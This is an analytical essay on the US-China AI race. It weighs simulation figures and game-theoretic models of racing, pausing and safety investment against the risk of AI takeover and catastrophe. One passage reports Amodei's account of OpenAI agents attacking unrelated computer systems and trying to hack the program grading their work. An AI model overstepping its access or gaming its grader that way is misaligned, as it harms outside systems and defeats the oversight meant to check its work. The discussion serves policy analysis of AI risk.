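Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

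A limit on the computing power used to improve AI could do more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to move most of their computing power from improving AI to serving customers and safety research, and to disclose how they use it so that independent auditors can check. They estimate that capping the share used to improve AI at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of explosive progress by about a year. They think a year would probably still be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate a lasting agreement.

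These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't confirm one another. They do show where its researchers disagree with Amodei. He thought in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and he believes that careful developers can make it very small. Lifland thinks that making it very small will take many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good practice will be enough for future systems, but agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. If safety requires one extra year, the US lead might cover most of it, but ten years would require an agreement with China.

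Britain is trying to start wider negotiations. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which his government will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These could help countries trust one another, but they do not include a limit on the pace of development.

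Chinese officials and the Communist Party have expressed more concern about AI. In November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, published by the Chinese outlet ifeng. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language about such risks in such an authoritative Chinese publication. This concern makes a one-in-eight chance of agreement more plausible, although China has not publicly offered to slow its own development if the United States does the same.

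## How much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe

In the simulation, racing is worth 0.754 and leaving transformative AI to China is worth 0.722, on the assumption that an American winner runs a 10% risk of catastrophe. If *p* stands for that risk and nothing else changes, racing breaks even when

0.53 × (1 − *p*) × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.64 = 0.722

This gives a *p* of about 16%, so six extra percentage points of danger in an American project are enough to reverse the result.

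The simulation's author personally expects far more danger than that. In a discussion of the post, the author put the overall risk of catastrophe at about 60%, mostly from scenarios with a race, and the risk without a race at about 45%. The post used lower figures to take the perspective of a typical reader. With the author's own figures, racing has the lower expected value:

Racing: 0.40 × 0.884 ≈ 0.35

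Not racing: 0.55 × 0.85 ≈ 0.47

The second number in each product is the average value of the futures that avoid catastrophe, which is 0.884 with a race and 0.85 without one. Since 0.85 is 96% of 0.884, racing has the higher mean only if humanity's chance of survival with a race is at least 96% of its chance without one. The two chances are almost equal in the simulation's inputs, but the ratio is 73% on the author's own estimates.

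The simulation raises China's risk from 15% to 20% when China hurries, but it has no figure for an American project that doesn't hurry. It therefore cannot show how much of the American project's 10% risk comes from hurrying. Estimating that requires a model in which developers choose how careful to be.

### Why competitors give up caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. All teams have the same "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing. An enmity of 0.4 means that each team considers a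 rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's victory is worth (1 − *e*) · *s* to it, where *e* is the enmity. Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is larger than that, which is the same as *e* · *s* > Δ. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

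*s* = Δ / *e*

or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. A longer lead allows more caution, and greater enmity allows less.

In the 2016 model, greater enmity makes winning more valuable and also makes the race more dangerous. The simulation treats these as separate inputs, so it holds the danger of a race fixed when the Chinese futures lose value. In the simulation, a good future is worth 0.95 if the United States wins and 0.80 if a hurried China does, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.16. If both sides felt that way and the leader was ahead by 0.1 in capability, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.63. If a Chinese victory were worth only 0.40, and China felt the same about an American one, enmity would be about 0.58 and that safety level would fall to 0.17. The units of capability are abstract, so the direction of this change matters more than the levels themselves.

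Making it less painful to lose the race has the opposite effect. Bova and colleagues propose that developers pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes, which would leave less to compete for. Aschenbrenner's idea of offering China a share of the benefits could work the same way if the United States committed to it at the start of the race rather than after winning.

A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but they keep racing above that size even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value for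 them.

Dziuda explains this in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy. A catastrophe hurts a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a company, a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and a catastrophe, which has a 40% chance of happening, costs every company 20. Achieving AGI then has an expected value of

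0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

A company that stays out of the race while a rival continues has an expected payoff of −8, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the prize. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is −5. It would still join if doing so raised the risk of catastrophe for everyone from 40% to almost 52%. Both companies would be better off if neither built AGI, which would give each a payoff of 0.

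Giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward in this model, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can make the race safer, because companies can spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could then increase the danger, while merging companies could reduce it. This matters for a race between nations because a government that relies on several competing companies to beat China also faces a domestic race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure between countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures if they think others are not doing so.

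### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the trade between speed and safety. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. At each moment, the hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, is

λ = (*h* + *k* · *v*) · e^(−*S*)

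Here *h* is the danger of having a system of the current capability in use, and it builds up over time. *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable system, and *v* is the speed at which capability rises. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger. When companies put 5% of their computing power into safety research, each month of work removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a year removes about 64%.

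If the hazard over the whole period adds up to *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so an *H* of about 1.39 gives a 75% chance. Going slower lets developers reach each level of capability with more knowledge, but it also means spending longer at each level.

Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, unless a common rule sets the same share for all of them, at the level that is best for the companies jointly.

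| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

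The gap between 18 and 69 months arises because a racing company needs a larger reduction in risk to justify waiting than companies under a common rule do. Under the common rule, the only drawback of a month's delay is that the companies' rewards arrive later, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. Another month is therefore worthwhile if it lowers *H* by at least 0.0025. A company racing against two others removes only a third of the danger by waiting alone that a joint slowdown would remove, so the reduction from a joint slowdown would have to be three times as large to justify its waiting. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning the market, since a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. With both effects included, a racing company will wait another month only if a joint slowdown of that length would lower *H* by at least 0.083, or 33 times as much as under the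 common rule.

The race would be much slower with only one of the two problems. If the commercial prize did not depend on speed, the risk would be 12%. If each company fully accounted for the danger its own research created but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%.

The common rule also looks better if only people alive today count. It would lower the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. About 3% of those people would die during the extra 51 months at the world's present death rate of roughly 0.8% a year, or 10% at the higher rate Bostrom's model assumes.

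All these figures describe an illustrative scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan then adjusted the importance of a head start until three racing companies chose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore assumes how fast the companies race and calculates how fast they would go under a common rule. It also leaves out the benefits customers would lose from delay.

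Other estimates of the danger are lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. In a version of the model that starts from 25%, a common rule cuts the risk to 3.8%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, competition can no longer explain the speed assumed in the model, because the companies would go faster than that even if a head start won them nothing.

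### What these risks do to the simulation

Gan's common rule partly resembles the simulation's case in which China builds alone and without hurry, although it is not one of the simulation's two policies. In Gan's model, a single developer with no rivals would choose the same pace as a group under a common rule, and the extra 51 months are close to the four years that the simulation adds when China builds alone. The comparison is generous because it treats China as a single developer, when it has several.

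The next table shows the means for racing and not racing, given the risks assumed on each line. The first figure in each pair is for racing, and the last column again halves the value of both Chinese futures.

| Risk of catastrophe with and without a race | Original values | Chinese futures worth half |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation's inputs: 14.7% and 15% | **0.75**, 0.72 | **0.60**, 0.36 |
| Author's own estimates: 60% and 45% | 0.35, **0.47** | **0.28**, 0.23 |
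| Gan, lower case: 25% and 3.8% | 0.66, **0.82** | **0.53**, 0.41 |
| Gan, main case: 75% and 5.8% | 0.22, **0.80** | 0.18, **0.40** |

With the original values, racing is the better choice only under the simulation's own inputs. With the lower values for China, it is the better choice in every case except Gan's main one, because racing then needs to preserve just 60% of the chance of survival instead of 96%. People who fear a Chinese victory can therefore accept the author's pessimism about AI and still favor racing. But if the 2016 model is right, they should expect a more hostile and less careful race, so they cannot use the right-hand column and assume that the risks stay the same.

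### Audits without a speed limit

The White House Accord provides for audits but sets no speed limit. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because a company still gains as much as before from arriving early.

Audits could still lower the risk by making companies put more of their computing power into safety research. If every company raised that share from 5% to 25%, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would not fall further because the companies would respond to the added protection by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

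Something similar happens if audits make safety research more productive. If each month of work produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the companies' old pace, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up. Across the improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6% would nearly double the chance of survival, so Gan's figures are not an argument against audits. The model may exaggerate how much companies would speed up, because it leaves income from customers out of their payoffs. At a 25% safety share, racing companies would leave no computing power for paying customers, which no real company could keep up for long. On the other hand, the model assumes that companies would actually do the extra safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence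 on whether the common measures developers have adopted voluntarily work in the long term.

Gan identifies one other way to slow the race. If companies published every advance in capability immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But Chinese developers could read the publications too, so a government that wants to stay ahead of China is unlikely to choose this.

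### When delay adds danger

Slowing down can also make things worse. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a test for a short pause after which development continues as it would have done. The pause lowers the risk if

*m* · *A* > *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained per month, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current system. At the start of the takeoff, *m* · *A* is 0.086 × 1.39 ≈ 0.119, while *w* is only about 0.002, so a month's pause is very worthwhile. By the end, the current system is dangerous in itself and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research continues at its usual rate during the pause, stopping begins to add risk at about month 16 of an 18-month takeoff. If the developer moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety, stopping pays for almost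 another month.

Delay can also raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, cutting capability research to 7.7% of computing power stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous systems for longer. A rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most near the end of the takeoff.

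A pause can also leave unused computing power to accumulate, so that development jumps ahead when it resumes. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even if researchers learn nothing during it, because the developer later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. Pauses that begin after about month 13 raise the risk instead. The benefit of an early pause also depends on the assumption that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If very rapid advances are much more dangerous, catching up after an early pause could also add risk.

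Gan compared several policies under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. The table shows the change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Policy | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | −71 | −15 |
| A pause, with the freed computing power moved to safety | −68 | −21 |
| A cap on monthly risk | −74 | +24 |
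| Only older models may help with AI research | −36 | +12 |

The two policies that move computing power into safety early lowered the risk in every case. The other two cause most of their delay late in the takeoff, which helps in only some cases.

How developers use a delay can matter more than its length. In Gan's first paper, a common rule that allowed 12 months of delay left a 47% risk, with safety research still at 5% of computing power. In the second paper, a company uses the same 12 months to devote all its computing power to safety, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The risk falls to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. But customers get nothing for 30 months. A company in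 a race could hardly accept that, even though the loss is only 13% of the value of its services over five years.

### Does safety research need more advanced systems?

Amodei used to accept the argument that safety research has to wait for advanced AI. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he considered current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

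Amodei's evidence includes the attack by OpenAI's agents on unrelated computer systems. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at his own company. Researchers can study such behavior now, before AI is capable enough to make it catastrophic, so the argument was a much better reason to keep going in 2023 than it is today.

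Future systems may be more useful for safety research than current ones. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down mostly late in the takeoff, when smarter AIs can help with alignment and government. Gan tested how much this matters, assuming a 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety.

| Assumption about safety research | Best time to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
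|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive by the end | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive, and half of early knowledge becomes useless | Month 9 | 30% | 27% |

Even in the last case, waiting for better systems before pausing lowers the risk by only about three percentage points, while without a pause the risk is 75%. Waiting would help more if researchers learned almost nothing about later systems from working on early ones. But that would be an argument for a late pause, which is very hard in a close race.

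### Does effort make much difference?

The simulation's author added that delay might help little because success might depend mostly on whether alignment turns out to be easy. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

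Gan points out that nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The 8.3% in the model comes from the AI Futures Project's example, in which good regulation cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan assumed that this regulation would work like a year's pause, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to cut the risk that much.

The same uncertainty explains much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland over how many extra years safety requires. Gan considers capping risk at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. This cap delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as the model assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Only the 12-month delay might fit within the American lead.

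Effort could also matter a lot even if the difficulty of alignment usually decides the outcome. Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is so easy that even a hurried project succeeds, a 10% chance that it is so hard that every project fails, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere in between. If haste causes failure in a quarter of the in-between cases, it adds 5 percentage points to the overall risk. In the simulation, racing stops being the better option if it adds about 3.6 points to each country's risk. The author's later comments follow similar reasoning. Obvious precautions, such as monitoring the reasoning that models write out, would deal with some of the danger, but the remaining cases would be those where the problem is really hard. The author concluded that racing is "pretty bad for safety".

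In the simulation's inputs, China's risk falls from 20% in a race to 15% when it takes four more years. If the extra time is the only cause, each month removes about 0.7% of the remaining hazard, less than a tenth of Gan's 8.3%. If each month removed about 1.3%, China's risk without a race would fall to about 11%, and not racing would be as good as racing. With the simulation's other inputs, the case for racing therefore depends on safety research being less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes. This comparison is rough, because some of the four years would come before the takeoff, when safety research may be less productive.

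That break-even exists only because the simulation assigns a safe Chinese future almost the same value as an American one. If both Chinese futures are worth half as much, racing is worth 0.60 at the simulation's level of danger and even a perfectly safe Chinese project is worth only 0.425, so no improvement in China's safety could make up the difference.

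## What arriving first is worth

Racing is worthwhile only if it makes a country more likely to arrive first, if the lead lasts, and if the world is better off because that country leads. These factors multiply, so doubt about any one reduces the value of racing. In the simulation, an American victory has an expected value of 0.855 and a victory by a hurried China 0.64, so each percentage point that racing adds to the American chance of winning raises the expected value by about 0.002. The simulation has no separate input for how long a lead lasts, but the values chosen for the futures take it into account.

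### The chance of being first

The United States wins only 53% of the simulated races because the two countries' arrival dates are independent. A reader suggested assuming instead that China finishes one year behind, give or take a year. The American chance of winning then rises to about 84% and racing is worth about 0.82, so cooperation needs a 38% chance of success to match it.

The author later linked the dates and reported no perceptible change in the results, which is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. The mean for racing would move by less than 0.01 only if the American chance of winning stayed below about 58%. With a one-year lead, that requires a standard deviation of about five years or more in the gap between the two countries. Either the revised model left the gap very uncertain, or the link did not work as intended.

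Most recent estimates put the American lead at well under a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about 8 months behind. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models might fall up to 9 months behind, partly because of export controls.

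Other reports describe the gap as almost closed. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% in October. Estimates in percentages and in months can both be right, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Since January, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by eight points on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores about 152 on that index, so eight points is a gap of roughly 5%, but it represents four months of progress.

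The lead also varies between abilities. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly worse than the best models at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links this result to an American official's accusation that Moonshot had "distilled" an Anthropic model, meaning it had trained its own model on that model's outputs.

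If Chinese developers depend on such copying, going faster does less to lengthen the American lead, because each new American model also helps China. The forum post *China won't win the AI race* compares this to accelerating a tow truck to get away from the car it is towing. The lead would then depend more on preventing copying than on speed. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview for *China closes the technology gap with the US* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

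The United States is much further ahead of China in computing power than in models. The AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, against 15% for China. The group still expected a lead in models of only three to six months through 2028, partly because American chips are divided among competing companies. Google had about 15% of the world's total and OpenAI 5–10%, while China might combine 10% in one national project. Methods also leak quickly between companies and countries. The group expects China to make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or later in that decade if the United States enforces its export controls strictly. A race that lasts into the 2030s would therefore favor China more than a shorter one.

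*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander, is more optimistic about the American position. Alexander puts the American advantage in computing power at tenfold and thinks it gives a lead of one to two years. He estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, reducing the advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. On his scale, that is a delay of only three to six days. Selling China the chips that Nvidia wanted to sell would do far more damage, because it could cut the American advantage in new computing power from tenfold to about twofold, a loss of 8 to 17 months on the same scale. The US government has since allowed some sales, although *China won't win the AI race* reports that China has been refusing the chips to build up its own industry.

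The next table shows what leads of different lengths are worth in the simulation if the gap between the two countries has a standard deviation of one year.

| American lead | Chance that the US is first | Mean for racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.75 |
| 3 months | 60% | 0.77 |
| 7 months | 72% | 0.79 |
| 12 months | 84% | 0.82 |
| 24 months | 98% | 0.85 |

On these inputs, racing has a higher mean than leaving the field to China, which is worth 0.722, as long as the United States has at least a 38% chance of winning, so racing can have the higher mean even without a U.S. lead.

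But a country that is ahead can also spend part of its lead on safety. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and uses three of them this way, while China keeps its pace. The American chance of arriving first falls from 72% to 63%, which lowers the mean by about 0.019. To make up for this, the safety work must cut the risk of an American catastrophe from 10% to below about 6.8%. In Gan's model, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard. At that rate, three months would cut the risk only to 7.8%, so full speed would be slightly better.

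The result changes if AI is more dangerous. With a 25% risk for the United States and 35% for a hurried China, the three months would need to remove only about 3 percentage points of American risk, and at Gan's rate they would remove 5. People who think the danger is high should therefore be more willing to give up part of a lead to reduce it, even if they badly want the United States to win.

### How long a lead lasts

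Advocates of racing hope for a decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom coined in 2014. Mateusz separates four claims that advocates often treat as one: that AI could give a superpower such an advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing for it is still the best policy once rivals respond. A person who accepts the first three claims can still oppose racing by rejecting the fourth.

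Mateusz argues that even an enormous technological lead may not be enough, citing the people of North Sentinel Island, who have only stone-age technology yet have violently resisted every attempt at contact. The example is weak evidence about a contest between superpowers because, as Mateusz concedes, industrialized countries have little to gain from the island.

Technological leads usually fade. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), Alexander points out that the pioneers of electricity, cars and computers got rich without giving their countries lasting power over others, and that every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is usually more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind still has systems, though worse ones.

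Alexander made an exception for an AI that improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. But he doubted that anyone could control such a system, because its developers would have no time to correct it at one level of ability before it reached a far higher one. Arriving first would be worth most when it was also most dangerous. He was skeptical that progress would be so sudden, because developers have limited computing power. His exception deserves more weight now than it did in 2023, because AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors.

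A lead could also grow more gradually. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two economies, a leader and a follower, that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But the follower can imitate the leader's technology and catch up in using it.

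When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on four numbers. Let *a* and *b* be the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and in use would shrink on their own. Let *β* be the strength of the effect of use on quality, and *ρ* the strength of the effect of quality on use. If both gaps would shrink on their own, the lead still grows when

*β* · *ρ* > *a* · *b*

For example, if each gap would otherwise shrink at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, and the lead grows if *β* and *ρ* are both above 0.2. A lead can therefore last even if rivals copy quickly and AI does not directly speed up its own development.

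Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with widely varying inputs. In about 21% of the runs, the two economies were on course to move back toward equality. In another 28%, they were moving apart, but the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's.

That last figure reflects the chosen inputs more than the likely future. In 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI quality reinforced itself. Sytsma drew the rate of this self-reinforcement uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of all runs. A hundredfold gap appeared in roughly 78% of the runs with a positive rate and only about 5% of the others. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a 20% chance would therefore put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 20%, not 51%.

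The length of the initial head start mattered less. When investment adjusted quickly, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, while the share heading back to equality stayed near 20%. A few extra months gained by racing can make a growing lead larger, but they have little effect on whether a lead grows or fades.

Even in runs with self-reinforcing progress, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. A follower that waited until the leader was five times richer, then strongly restricted the leader's chips and supply chains, prevented the gap in only 12% of these cases. Without self-reinforcing progress, the same response worked in 93% of cases. The model assumes that AI stays under control and can replace human workers completely, and it leaves out alliances. Sytsma stresses that such an economic advantage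 doesn't mean the leader can coerce others.

If rivals can catch up within a year or two, the winner needs a plan for that time. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks advocates of racing to name the plan they prefer and explain why a government would choose it over something easier. The United States could sabotage Chinese projects by hacking, seek international approval for air strikes, license its technology to China, or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth before Chinese systems arrive.

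Gwern's comparison is with the Manhattan Project. Its leaders set out to beat Germany to the bomb, but when it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, they did not decide what to do with their lead. The mathematician John von Neumann favored a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Gwern notes that this might have preserved the American monopoly, but that the United States was never going to do it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws the same lesson and questions whether the United States could keep a monopoly on advanced AI unless its advantage were immediately decisive.

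Aschenbrenner proposes using part of a two-year lead to proceed cautiously and then bargaining with China. His plan meets Gwern's demand for a stated goal, but it requires a lead about three times as long as the present one and a future American government willing to share what it has won.

A country may also gain more from using AI widely than from building the best model. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and are not aiming for AGI. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind while putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner than the United States does. This strategy is sensible if AI progresses like earlier technologies, but it would fail if the American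 lead suddenly widened.

Doubts about how long a lead lasts weaken the case for racing without directly supporting the case for stopping. If leads are temporary, losing the race matters less, but a catastrophe caused by haste is still permanent. The simulation's values assume that the first country shapes the future permanently. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of this, and that otherwise a safe future is worth 0.875 whoever came first. Racing's advantage then falls from 0.031 to about 0.017, and about 2 extra percentage points of danger in each country would cancel it, down from 3.6.

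### An American-led or a Chinese-led future

In the simulation, a safe future is worth 0.95 if the United States leads, 0.85 if an unhurried China leads, and 0.80 if a hurried China leads. The unhurried case is worth more because it leaves more time to reflect on moral questions, consult the public and undo attempts to seize power. One reason the author rated Chinese-led futures so highly was that Xi Jinping and his likely successors did not seem to resemble the worst dictators in history. The author also wrote that the People's Republic had not started wars or killed large parts of its population. That claim fits Xi's time in office better than the whole history of the People's Republic. It invaded Vietnam in 1979, and its policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people around 1960.

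The author also would not give up 10% of their lifespan to avoid living like an average Chinese citizen. Taken literally, this means that such a life is worth at least 90% of the author's own. 90% of 0.95 is 0.855, which is close to the value of 0.85. But the remark is about China today, where the government still depends on its people, and a government with robotic forces might not.

A small change in these values reverses the result. Not racing matches racing when the value of a safe, unhurried Chinese future is

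0.754 / 0.85 ≈ 0.89

Raising that value from 0.85 to 0.89 therefore erases racing's advantage, and nobody can estimate the value of a whole future that precisely. With linked arrival dates, however, the break-even rises to about 0.97, which is higher than the value of an American future in the simulation. Anyone who accepts those dates and thinks an American-led future would be better needs some other reason to oppose racing, such as a larger increase in danger.

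Alexander thinks the winner's identity would matter little if AI compressed thousands of years of progress into a few. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that China put Uyghurs in camps because it feared a revolt, and that a ruler nobody could overthrow would have no such fear. With almost unlimited wealth, any ruler who was not a sadist could let people live as they liked, and he believes that Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all qualify. If he is right and all safe futures are equally good, racing and not racing are almost equally good in the simulation, where the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 85.3% with racing and 85% without it.

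But rulers can have motives for repression other than fear of revolt. A reader of *China won't win the AI race* suggested that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity better than human officials can. A ruler who wants people to hold particular beliefs would have a use for this even if those people could not rebel. Alexander also accepts that some political questions would remain, such as when people may have children and who gets the nearest stars. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. That influence would matter especially if the first rules were hard to change later.

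*China won't win the AI race* concludes, partly on safety grounds, that a Chinese victory would not be much worse than an American one. A party preoccupied with keeping power has a strong motive to stop an AI that might take it away, and China seems more willing than the United States to let other goals slow AI down. Chinese courts, for example, have protected workers whom companies wanted to replace with AI. But Chinese officials might hide bad news from their superiors, and a worried employee could not safely warn the public.

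The author, a citizen of an American ally, would still slightly prefer an American victory, but expects that victory to help an oligarchy entrench itself. One reader objected that people wrongly imagine "democracy" controlling an American AGI, when control would go to whoever held power at the time.

The simulation gives this danger little weight. Its author put the chance of a seizure of power in the United States at 35% but still valued the American future at 0.95. If that future would be worth 1 without a seizure, a seizure can lower its value by only about 0.14. Someone who considers lasting tyranny a disaster would need to subtract much more, for both countries.

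The following table assumes that a safe future is worth 0.2 under lasting tyranny and 1 otherwise, whichever country leads. It keeps the simulation's risks of catastrophe and its 53% chance of an American victory. The last column gives the increase in each country's risk of catastrophe that would cancel the advantage of racing.

| Chance of tyranny if the US leads | Chance of tyranny if China leads | Racing's advantage | Extra danger that cancels it |
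|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 0.002 | 0.3 points |
| 35% | 45% | 0.04 | 6 points |
| 35% | 70% | 0.13 | 23 points |
| 10% | 70% | 0.23 | 33 points |

The advantage of racing depends mainly on how much more likely tyranny is if China wins than if the other country does, so a low opinion of China's government is not enough to justify racing. If tyranny is equally likely whichever country wins, almost any added danger makes racing the worse choice. A large difference can justify a good deal of added danger.

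The race could also change that difference, since a secret crash program would concentrate power in a few hands. If it raised the chance of tyranny under the United States from 35% to 45%, and the chance under China was also 45%, racing's advantage would almost disappear. Stronger checks on power at home would increase that advantage. If the chance of tyranny under China is 70%, lowering the chance under the United States from 35% to 10% adds about 0.095 to the value of racing. That is slightly more than the United States would gain by raising its chance of winning from 53% to 84%.

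## Whether rivals slow down when one side does

In the simulation, China is certain to build transformative AI first if the United States does not race. A reader objected that each side speeds up when the other does, so China might well slow down if the United States did. The author agreed and described two policies that the simulation leaves out. The United States could slow down and still be more likely than not to build it first, or it could stop and raise enough alarm that China slowed down too. As a simple fix, the reader suggested giving the United States some chance of building it first even if it does not race.

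### If slowing down does not mean losing

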